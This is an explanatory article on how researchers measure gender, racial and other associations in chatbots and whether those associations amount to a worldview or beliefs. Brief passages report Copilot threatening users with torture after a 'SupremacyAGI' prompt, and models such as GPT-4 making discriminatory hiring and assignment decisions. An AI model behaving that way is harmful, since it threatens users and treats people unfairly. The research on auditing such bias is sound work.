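# Inferring a chatbot's worldview from its associations, and the limits of auditing them

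## What associations and worldviews are in a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to reply in the role of an assistant. In learning to predict text, a model also picks up associations, which are learned links that make one word or idea more likely, or more active inside the model, when another is present. Chatbots need most of these associations, such as the one between "Paris" and "France". Others link jobs to sexes or nationalities to temperaments. For example, a chatbot that gives a balanced answer about men in nursing may still make nearly every nurse it invents a woman.

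Whether such links show that the model has a worldview depends a good deal on what "association" and "worldview" mean, and on how a model could come to have either. A worldview here is a set of beliefs, values and framings that guides what the model does.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine how it computes these probabilities. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that have between 82 million and about 1.6 billion weights.

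The weights start out random. During training, developers feed in a stretch of real text, compare the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a confident miss costs a lot. Then they repeat this, over an amount of text that no person could read. OLMo 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, went through 2.46 trillion tokens, according to Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*

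A language model's weights stay the same once training ends. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces while it processes a particular text, so the same weights produce different activations for a text about nurses than for one about carburettors.

A model at this stage is called a base model, and it makes a poor chatbot. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model might follow the question "What's the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because runs of similar questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses and used reinforcement learning, which makes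 high-scoring outputs more likely, to bring the model closer to the character of a helpful assistant.

OLMo 3, a later family of open models from the institute that made OLMo 7B, goes through a longer version of this process. After the base stage come supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each stage adjusts the weights from the previous one, so an association from the base stage may or may not survive to the last, and one has to test the model to find out.

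### "Nurse" and "she"

Researchers use "association" for patterns in a model's training text, in its output and inside its network. The association between "nurse" and "she", for example, appears in all three.

Words co-occur when they appear near each other, and counting co-occurrences doesn't require running a model. Thaler and colleagues counted them in Dolma, the text collection used to train OLMo 7B. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations, split the documents into sentences, and counted the gendered words that shared a sentence with the occupation's name. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, including jobs in care work, home management and support services. A model can learn associations from these co-occurrences, but the counts alone don't show that it has.

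An output association is a pairing that shows in what the model writes or in the probabilities it computes. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and read off the probabilities of the next word: about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". Their measure is the ratio of the unstereotyped pronoun to the stereotyped one, here 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, where a model with no lean either way would score 1. A low ratio alone could mean that "she" is simply frequent after "said that". So they swapped "nurse" for "man" and left the rest of the sentence alone, and the ratio rose to about 13.1. The word "nurse" is doing the work. (Association tests, which measure how strongly a model pairs members of one category with members of another, are a more systematic way of getting at such pairings.)

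The same pairing appears in longer text. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write short biographies of fictional workers from prompts that didn't specify the worker's sex. Across all training stages combined, the odds that the model made the worker female were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist.

Finally, an internal link is a connection between the parts of the network that respond to "nurse" and the parts that raise the probability of "she". Finding one requires an intervention. Vig and colleagues ran the sentence with "man" and recorded the value of a chosen neuron (one entry in an activation) at that word. They then ran the "nurse" sentence, replaced the neuron's value with the recorded one without changing the input, and measured how far the pronoun ratio moved. If it moves, part of the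 effect of "nurse" passes through that neuron. They found that a small fraction of the neurons, most of them in the earliest layers, had as much effect as all of them together. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the gender swap had almost no effect, so the link comes from training.

Researchers have continued to report similar findings since GPT-2. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes "gender neurons" in the lower layers of language models. Words such as "nurse" and "guard" activate these neurons, which push the predictions towards one sex or the other. Other researchers look for whole concepts instead of single neurons, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

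Co-occurrence, internal links and output associations often appear together. The text pairs two words, training builds a link between them, and the link shows in the output. For example, the OLMo 7B base model follows the proportions in Dolma closely and exaggerates them a little. But any of the three can occur without another.

A model's output can show an association that its fine-tuning text doesn't. Gadhia and colleagues found that, with the job and the other conditions held equal, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. When they searched the fine-tuning text for the cause, they found that female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%. Where the text mentions the 15 jobs in the study, it mostly pairs them with men, except for caregiving and secretarial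 work. So for most of these jobs, the output shifted toward women even though the text favors men.

Part of the first jump may come from the prompt's wording, which was different for the base model because it cannot follow instructions. The later rise cannot come from the wording, because all the fine-tuned versions received the same prompt, but the margins of error around the three figures overlap widely. No one counted the pairings in the preference data, either. The result does rule out the simple explanation that the fine-tuning text uses "she" more often and the model copies it.

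It is also easy to find associations in training text that a model's output doesn't match. Dolma pairs most occupations with men, yet OLMo 7B Instruct, the most heavily fine-tuned version that Thaler and colleagues looked at, over-represents women in most of them. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) finds that recent chatbots write many more female characters than GPT-2 did, but that the order of jobs from most male to most female still largely follows the stereotype. An auditor could therefore accurately report from the same outputs that the association has reversed, based on the share of women in each job, or that it has persisted, based on how the jobs rank.

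Associations inside a model can also fail to appear in its output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that when a picture left a worker's sex unclear, models that take both images and text wrote "male" for most occupations, even where their activations leaned female, and even for jobs that women overwhelmingly hold. The mismatch may be less marked in text-only chatbots. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found a milder mismatch in language models, where the gender that a model's activations encode for a first name is only loosely correlated with its biased job predictions for people of that name.

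### What would make it a worldview

A worldview has to be a set of beliefs, values and framings that is stable across wordings, extends to questions not yet asked, and affects what the model does. An association between "nurse" and "she" would not be enough to show one, even if all the evidence for it agreed, because it is a fact about only two words.

Stability comes first because chatbots are so sensitive to phrasing. An attitude that appears under only one phrasing is due at least as much to the phrasing as to the model. In February 2024, for example, a Reddit user addressed Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" and complained of being legally required to worship it. Copilot played along, and when other users copied the prompt, it threatened some of them with torture. Microsoft patched the fault within days. Few people would call tyranny Copilot's worldview, since it took one peculiar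 message to bring it out.

A worldview differs from a list of associations because it lets us predict responses we haven't measured. If a model associates "nurse" with women as part of a broader outlook that caring is women's work, we should be able to predict how it will answer a new question about fathers and parental leave. If we have to measure its response to every new question separately, the word "worldview" adds nothing to the measurements.

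How a model's associations affect its conduct matters because a model can state opinions on request that affect nothing else it does. If a model endorses equal treatment in conversation but ranks male applicants lower for hospital ward jobs, then a bias against men, rather than its stated opinion, is guiding its rankings.

Framings are easier to miss in a worldview than beliefs and values, but *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and the University of Washington, shows why they belong there. It examines ontology, meaning the assumptions about what exists, and about what a thing is, that limit what people allow themselves to talk or think about. According to Stanford HAI's own summary, *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with spreading branches and no roots. When she added that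 she was from Iran, it drew a tree with stereotypically Iranian patterns in a desert, again without roots. The tree had roots only when she used the prompt "everything in the world is connected, make me a picture of a tree".

An analysis of values would examine whose landscapes and drawing styles the pictures leave out. The Iranian version partly and clumsily addresses that complaint, but it doesn't address where a tree ends. A tree can be a separate object standing on the ground, or part of a network of roots and fungi that exchanges water and carbon. Drawing the first kind presupposes that view of trees, even if nobody holds an opinion about them.

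The group then asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Google's Bard) 14 questions, including "What is a human?" Some replies acknowledged that cultures and disciplines disagree, but all the definitions described a biological individual. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after a prompt about non-Western philosophies, so it had evidently learned the idea but didn't offer it by default. Haghighi and colleagues point out that if a therapy chatbot treats humans as individuals by default, it could rule out healing as something a community does together.

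The rootless tree and the solitary human look like the same assumption appearing in two places, as we would expect if it extended across topics, but the pictures and the definitions came from different systems. The group also asked each chatbot each question only once, in what it describes as a kind of thought experiment, so the results are not evidence that the answers are stable. Photographs of trees do not show roots, so a model trained on pictures may have learned how people depict trees and nothing about what a tree is. The study gives good reason to look for framings, but it does not establish that any of these chatbots has a settled one.

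### The inference from links to outlook

Anyone who reasons from a chatbot's associations to its worldview relies on four claims, usually without stating all of them:

1. Associations can be measured.
2. They show what the model holds, and not merely what it knows about.
3. What it holds is coherent enough to be a worldview.
4. The links that someone has examined stand for those that nobody has.

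Measuring a model's associations can go wrong even before any philosophical questions arise. Gadhia and colleagues could not identify the sex of the characters in OLMo 3's stories just by counting pronouns, because in a comparison set where the prompt had stated the sex, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. They used another language model as the judge, and it matched the stated sex 90.5% of the time. That accuracy is respectable, but the measurement of OLMo 3's associations still depends on the judge's own associations.

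A model can know about a claim without holding it. It knows about a claim if it can report it or imitate people who believe it, and it holds the claim if it relies on it in its own answers and actions. Base models are very good at imitation. Understanding AI gave 143 words of a new article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the model identified the journalist who wrote them. A model that can continue anybody's prose needs the associations in a sexist writer's prose, and it needs them just as much to continue an essay against sexism. Finding these associations in a model therefore does not show how the model uses them when it answers for itself.

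A worldview must also be coherent. A model might rely on the association between "nurse" and "she" in everything it writes without having a general view of men, women or work, much as a person can have a dozen prejudices that do not form a philosophy. A model could also have a coherent worldview that its pronouns do not reflect, in which case its associations would be poor evidence of that worldview.

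Audits also leave many associations untested. Vig and colleagues built 2,873 job sentences from 17 templates and 169 professions, which is thorough for one question about one kind of word. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, even before counting phrases, people or the context in which a pair appears. Even if the measurements on those sentences were flawless and the model coherently held the views inferred from them, pairs outside the sample could follow a different pattern.

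## Tests that measure associations from the outside

Most tests of associations in language models are adapted from tests that psychologists built for humans. All except the Word Embedding Association Test rely on what the model writes or how long it takes to write it, so anyone with access to a chatbot can run them, even on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Timing people

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues published in 1998, times people while they sort words. Participants press one key if a word belongs to the category on the left of the screen and another if it belongs to the category on the right. In the version about gender and careers, the words are men's names, women's names, career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding".

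The standard test has seven blocks, as Lee and Lai (2025) explain in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*. In the first two, the participant practises sorting men's and women's names, then career and family words. In the next two, the participant presses one key for men's names and career words and the other for women's names and family words. After another practice block, the last two blocks swap the pairing, so that men's names share a key with family words. The order of the two pairings usually varies between participants, so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

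The score compares the average reaction times under the two pairings. People usually respond faster when the categories that share a key fit a stereotype, and psychologists treat the delay under the other pairing as a measure of how strongly the concepts are linked in memory.

Participants never have to state an opinion, so the test can pick up associations they would deny. But its designer chooses all four categories, and the result is only a comparison between them. Someone who readily pairs men with careers can get the same score as someone who readily pairs women with families. If a participant's strongest association with women is something else, such as danger or religion, the test will not detect it.

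### Measuring angles between words

In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the IAT for software. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program computes for a word from the words around it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The WEAT measures how similar these directions are, instead of measuring reaction times.

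The usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths.

WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, men's names and women's names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (career words and family words). Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

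s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = [(mean of s over X) − (mean of s over Y)] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an example with four names and invented cosines:

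| | career | salary | family | wedding | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Paul | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1 |
| Amy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |

The men's names average 0.2 and the women's names −0.2, a difference of 0.4. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.224, gives an effect size of about 1.79. The largest possible value is 2, so this looks like a very strong association.

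It is also very weak evidence, because there are only four names. To check whether the result could be luck, the test reshuffles the target words into two new sets of the same sizes and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four names can be split in only six ways, one of which is the real split, so chance alone would produce a result like this one time in six. A large effect size can therefore be weak evidence when the word list is short.

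Caliskan and her co-authors took ten associations from the psychological literature, most of them from IAT studies, and used the original word lists, leaving out some rare words for which they had no vectors. According to Lee and Lai, the embeddings showed bias in the same direction as the human studies in every case. They placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, and men's names closer than women's names to career words.

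WEAT requires access to a model's internal vectors. It also suits an older kind of software, in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears. In a chatbot, the activation for "nurse" depends on the surrounding text, so a tester has to choose that text. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes a sentence version of the test that uses "bleached" templates, sentences with almost no content of their own. This gives the tester a vector for each word, but not necessarily the one that matters when the chatbot is writing a job reference. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) notes that studies comparing measurements of a model's vectors with its behaviour have found that the two do not always correlate.

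### Asking the model to pair the words

Testers who cannot see the vectors can give the model a sentence with blanks to fill in. Lin and Li's survey includes the template "[A] are nurses as [B] are surgeons", which makes the model assign a group to each job. Lee and Lai describe another team's test of such templates on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model tended to write that women are nurses as men are surgeons, but labelled the same sentences "wrong" when the team asked it to judge them.

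Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned this idea into a scored test. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, looked almost unbiased on the existing benchmarks. For instance, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers suspected that such benchmarks were too obvious.

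In the Word Association Test, the prompt contains a shuffled list of words and an instruction to write one of two labels after each. The labels might be the names Julia and Ben, and the words might include "wedding" and "office". The prompt doesn't mention gender or ask for an opinion.

Suppose the list has 10 career words and 10 family words. If the model gives Ben 8 of the career words and Julia 7 of the family words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A model that follows the stereotype on every word scores 1, one that reverses it on every word scores −1, and random answers average about 0.

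The article's examples follow this arithmetic, but its printed formula divides by the number of words each name received rather than the number of words in each category. In this case Ben received 11 words (8 career and 3 family) and Julia received 9, so the printed formula gives 8/11 + 7/9 − 1, or about 0.505. The difference is larger when the model assigns most of the words to one name. In the article's example of a more balanced model, Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, for a stated score of 0.29, while the printed formula would give 0.35.

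Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and the open models Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 Chat, the latter in three sizes. They drew 21 stereotypes from human studies: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age, weight and disability. The main runs took place between March and May 2024, so the results describe models that their developers have since replaced several times.

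On average the models leaned towards the stereotypes, and the larger models generally leaned further. Race produced the strongest results. When GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black" for 16 words, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". It was less extreme on science and gender. In one reply it assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl". Bai and colleagues count 19 of the 21 stereotypes as present, although the main replication table in their supporting information marks only 15 as consistent across the eight models.

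The race results depend heavily on the labels. The average score over the eight models was 0.705 with the words "black" and "white", but −0.027 with typical surnames instead. Some of the 0.705 may reflect an association with the colour, since English has many phrases in which "black" means something bad without referring to a person (a black mood, a black mark). But the near-zero score is only weak evidence that the models lack racial bias, because one of the surnames used for Black Americans was Johnson, which many white Americans share.

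Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 0.036 on careers and gender with the original prompt, 0.377 and 0.652 with two rewordings, and −0.024 when the prompt used synonyms. GPT-4's scores varied less across the first three prompts (0.762, 0.919 and 0.897), but its score fell to 0.174 with the synonyms. If an association must be stable across wordings to count towards a worldview, only some of these would qualify, and a tester who used a single prompt could not tell which.

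An average near zero can also be misleading, because a model whose strong preferences cancel out across runs can score about the same as one that mixes the words evenly every time. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.057 for Hispanic surnames over 50 runs, with a confidence interval from −0.219 to 0.333. On a scale from −1 to 1, an interval that wide for 50 runs is possible only if nearly every run scored close to one end or the other. The model probably sorted the list cleanly in most runs, with the pleasant words under one surname and the unpleasant words under the other, but the favoured surname changed from run to run.

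### From word lists to decisions

Bai and colleagues paired each stereotype with a decision, because an association that never affects what a model does is less of a worry. In the career example, the model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple. It then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each answer scores 1 if it goes against the marginalised group and 0 otherwise, so a model that favours neither group averages 0.5.

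The average across all models and decisions was 0.647. GPT-4 followed the stereotype about careers 86% of the time. The models refused to make about a fifth of the decisions, most often those involving guilt and weapons.

Most of these associations appear only when the model has to make a comparison. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying the humanities 100% of the time. When they asked it to divide the two subjects between a man and a woman, it assigned the woman to the humanities far more often than those figures would suggest. An auditor who asked only about individuals would have concluded that the model was mostly fair.

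To test whether the associations predict the decisions, the team had GPT-4 complete the word list and then make the decision in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If a discriminatory decision had a 50% chance at a score of 0, it would have about a 73% chance at a score of 1. The association score also predicted the decisions better than a WEAT-style measure did, though that measure used vectors from separate OpenAI models because GPT-4's own are not public.

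This is decent evidence that the two go together, but the design favors the test. GPT-4's own list of pairings was in its context when it made the decision, so the list may have influenced the choice directly. Bai and colleagues point out that the decisions mirror the word lists in content, which may limit how well the result applies to ordinary use.

Association scores match decisions less closely when the prompts are considered separately. Black, Hispanic and Asian surnames all had association scores close to zero, yet decisions went against those groups 72% to 78% of the time, for instance by giving the lower-status job to the minority candidate. Skin tone had one of the strongest association scores (0.781), but decisions were close to even (0.539). An auditor who used the word lists to choose which decisions to examine would have looked closely at skin tone and skipped the surnames.

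The Word Association Test needs no access to a model's internals and can easily be run thousands of times. It detects a tendency to match two given labels with two given sets of words. All 21 stereotypes it covers came from research on people, so the test cannot find a bias that people don't have or that psychologists haven't studied. Two of the test's developers later co-wrote *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models can form social biases of their own, for which no ready-made word list would exist.

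Researchers also dispute whether such a score reflects bias or only knowledge of stereotypes. The score can change when a model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models make a closer copy of the IAT possible because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in those steps. Lee and Lai treat this count as a counterpart to human reaction time. They argue that the model does a round of computation for every token, so a longer chain of reasoning takes more computation.

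Each prompt in the test begins with the word lists, in which names such as John and Steve represent men, words such as "salary" and "office" represent careers, and so on. The prompt then gives a rule. In one condition the rule fits the stereotype, and the model must always categorise men as related to career and women as related to family. In the other condition the rule is reversed. The prompt ends with a single name, such as Steve, which the model must assign to one of the two categories.

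The rule determines the answer, so a model that follows instructions will answer correctly in both conditions, whatever its associations. Only the amount of reasoning can differ. In Lee and Lai's illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to follow a rule that places Steve under "career" and 192 to follow one that places him under "family".

The study used the ten associations from the 2017 WEAT paper, with all the original words, and 20 phrasings of the question. It tested OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-3 8B.

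Their effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average token counts divided by their pooled standard deviation. On careers and gender, for example, o3-mini used 69.8 tokens on average when the rule fitted the stereotype and 98.6 when it didn't. The difference is 28.8 and the pooled standard deviation is about 49.9, so d is about 0.58. By the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A positive number in the table means that the model reasoned longer when the rule broke the familiar association:

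| Pairing tested | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Qwen-3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women with career or family | −0.64 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Men or women with mathematics or arts | −0.74 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Men or women with science or arts | −0.56 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| White or Black American names with pleasant or unpleasant words (first list) | −0.32 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
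| The same (second list) | −0.45 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same (third list) | −0.43 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Mental or physical illness with temporary or permanent | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
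| Musical instruments or weapons with pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.34 | 1.26 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 1.23 |

Four of the five models mostly behaved like human participants, taking longer when the rule went against the association. The effect was largest for o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average in those cases. For the other three, the effects on race were small, and two were too small to distinguish from zero.

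Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on all six tests about race and gender, reasoning longer when the rule matched the stereotype. It used an average of 280 tokens when pairing men with careers and women with family, and 213 for the reverse. On the tests about flowers, weapons and age it showed the usual pattern, so it wasn't simply insensitive to the associations.

In their abstract, Lee and Lai say the reversal was "likely" due to safety mechanisms that flagged or rejected sensitive pairings. Their data give this some support. Claude often recognised the test, and it mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times in its reasoning, compared with 7 times for DeepSeek-R1. Claude discussed the task's relevance to bias in about 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. Claude also refused 21% of the prompts, the highest rate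 of the five models, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule fitted the stereotype.

The details don't support this explanation very well, though. Claude mentioned the IAT far more often when the rule broke the stereotype (1,231 times against 441), yet it spent fewer tokens on those prompts. Refusals can't account for the reversal either. Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis, and putting them back hardly changed Claude's results. Nearly all the refusals concerned race, whereas the largest reversals were on gender, where Claude refused only 13 of about 1,900 prompts. Lee and Lai call the mechanism an open question in the body of the paper. Training that makes a model cautious about stereotypes could still be the cause, if it makes the model deliberate longer before it follows a rule that matches the stereotype, but nobody has shown that this happened.

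Refusals also reveal associations. In 85% of its refusals, o3-mini rejected a rule that broke the stereotype, so it refused to pair Black names with pleasant words more often than with unpleasant ones. Claude's refusals showed almost exactly the opposite pattern.

A tester needs only the token count for the main measurement, and the companies report this count, or something close to it, to paying users. Explaining why the count went up also requires the text of the reasoning, which was not available for o3-mini. That model's count is also coarse because it comes in multiples of 64, though averaging over hundreds of prompts makes up for much of the lost precision.

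A bigger difficulty is that a long chain of reasoning does not necessarily indicate a social bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models guess the answer as soon as they meet a question, and tend to reflect at excessive length when later reasoning conflicts with that guess. This fits Lee and Lai's results, since "Steve" might prompt the guess "career", which then conflicts with the rule. But the same would be true of any conflict, whether or not it involved a social group. Qwen-3 8B had an effect of 1.45 for flowers and insects and at most 0.47 for race and gender, and few people would object to a model having difficulty pairing "cockroach" with "pleasant". The test detects only that a pairing goes against the model's expectations, and, as with the earlier tests, somebody has to propose the pairing first.

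### Letting the model supply the words

Word-association networks relax that requirement. Abramski and colleagues build them from free associations, which are the words that a person or a model produces in response to a cue such as "nurse". The responses to many cues form a graph in which words are points and associations are lines between them. The graph makes indirect associations measurable. Psychologists have long explained priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to recognise, as activation that spreads through a network of concepts. Abramski and colleagues simulate this by activating one word on the graph, letting the activation spread along the lines, and measuring how much of it reaches another word.

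In a made-up example, 30% of the answers to "nurse" are "woman", 20% are "doctor" and none are "man", while 40% of the answers to "doctor" are "man". If one unit of activation starts at "nurse" and spreads in proportion to the answers, 0.3 reaches "woman" and 0.2 reaches "doctor" after one step. After the second step, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 reaches "man". The graph therefore shows a weak connection between "nurse" and "man", through "doctor", that doesn't appear in the direct answers.

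People can do the same task, so a tester can build a graph from their responses, run the same simulation on it and compare the results with the model's. Earlier chatbot tests don't allow such a direct comparison. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their score with a human IAT score, because one comes from word choices and the other from reaction times, and it isn't clear how to convert between them. Comparing a model with people matters when an auditor wants to know whether the model is more prejudiced than the people who wrote its training text, about as prejudiced, or prejudiced about different things. Abramski and colleagues compared several models with people on gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, and found that the biases matched in some respects and differed in others.

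The method builds a graph from a chatbot's answers to prompts, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Abramski and colleagues regard the graph as a stand-in for the internal representations, which is a reasonable hope but not established. A model's answers can differ from its representations, as when models that process images wrote "male" for workers whom their activations represented as more female. If fine-tuning has taught a chatbot to avoid certain answers, they will also be missing from its graph.

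Free answers can reveal associations that the tester didn't anticipate. If a model answered "nurse" with "strike" or "angel", those words would enter the graph, whereas a list headed by Julia and Ben would leave them out. But the tester still chooses the cues and which pairs of words in the graph to compare. Single-word cues also miss associations that depend on a longer context, such as one that a model makes only when a nurse is foreign, old, or giving the orders.

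## Whether an association shows a belief

A model that pairs "career" with men may believe something about men and careers, or it may only have learned that people make that connection. Pairing tests can't distinguish the two, because the model would produce the same pairings either way.

### Knowing, reproducing and relying

A model has information about a stereotype if it can describe or recognise it. It tends to reproduce the stereotype if its output follows the stereotype when nothing in the prompt calls for that. It relies on the stereotype if the stereotype changes a decision it makes, such as which applicant to interview.

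Suppose a forum uses a chatbot to flag sexist posts, and someone congratulates a newly qualified woman surgeon on "getting to help the doctors". To catch the insult, the chatbot has to link women in hospitals with nursing. An auditor who found that link would have learned only that the chatbot can recognize such insults. To learn whether it also applies the stereotype itself, the auditor would have to check whether every nurse it invents is a woman, and whether it ranks male applicants for nursing jobs below female ones.

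In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o one of Bai and colleagues' word lists, and it assigned all seven home and family words to Sara and all seven career words to John. When he then asked, "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender-role stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills got similar replies in more than ten runs, and comparable results from three other companies' models. He didn't report asking the same question after unbiased answers, so the question itself may have prompted some of the self-criticism. Still, the replies show that the model could identify the stereotype it had just reproduced.

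In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the word pairings six chatbots made with the opinions they stated. In the pairing test, the model filled two blanks from a shuffled list of ten words, five for each group. In the opinion test, it rated how much it agreed with a sentence stating the stereotype. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the stereotype about careers and family in 94% of the pairing runs, but agreed with the matching sentence only 12% of the time.

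The gap is less clear on other topics. A model that picked two different words at random would follow the stereotype about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), so GPT-4-Turbo's 27% on race is no evidence of a stereotype. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 55% of the sentences about men's and women's occupations, but the researchers had used US labour statistics to choose occupations dominated by one sex, so agreeing could be a correct report of who does the work.

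### From a pairing to a belief

The argument that a pairing reveals a belief needs several steps:

1. Given a list of words, the model pairs careers with men and family with women.
2. It does so because of a learned link, and not because of how the task is set up.
3. The link represents something as true, for instance that men are better suited to careers.
4. The model uses that representation when it answers other questions and makes decisions.
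5. So the model believes that men are better suited to careers.

Pairing tests establish the first step for many models. The second is less secure, because the prompt requires a label for every word and there is no correct answer. Hills thinks ChatGPT interprets the request as one for stereotypical responses. The model might have mixed the names evenly, so its falling back on the stereotype is worth knowing about, but this shows only a tendency to reproduce the stereotype, which nobody disputes.

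The third step, from association to belief, is the weakest. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, grants that models may have internal states that represent the world, but points out that even in minds with beliefs, not every such state is a belief. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false one is defective, but the pairing "career, Ben" is neither true nor false. It fits equally well with the claims that men are better suited to careers, that more men than women hold management jobs, and that people commonly associate careers with men. Someone could accept either of the last two without being prejudiced.

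The fourth step is a matter for experiment. Psychologists have been arguing about the human version of it for years.

### What the human test measures

Researchers traditionally took the Implicit Association Test to measure unconscious attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to express. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, by Molly Apsel and Michael Jones, describes a rival view that has gained support over the past decade. On this view, people automatically keep track of which things occur together in their surroundings, and a high score reflects those surroundings more than a personal prejudice. The WEAT results support this view, because word embeddings show such associations without having personal prejudices. People's scores on the test correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report, but this fits both views, because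 people may hide an attitude or be unaware of it.

The two camps also disagree about how well the test predicts conduct. In a 2009 review, Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between scores on race tests and measures of behaviour or judgement. Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about 0.15 in 2013. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 6% of the variation in conduct in the first review and 2% in the second. Most of the difference arises because Oswald's team included many results where theory didn't predict a link, while Greenwald's kept mainly to those where it did.

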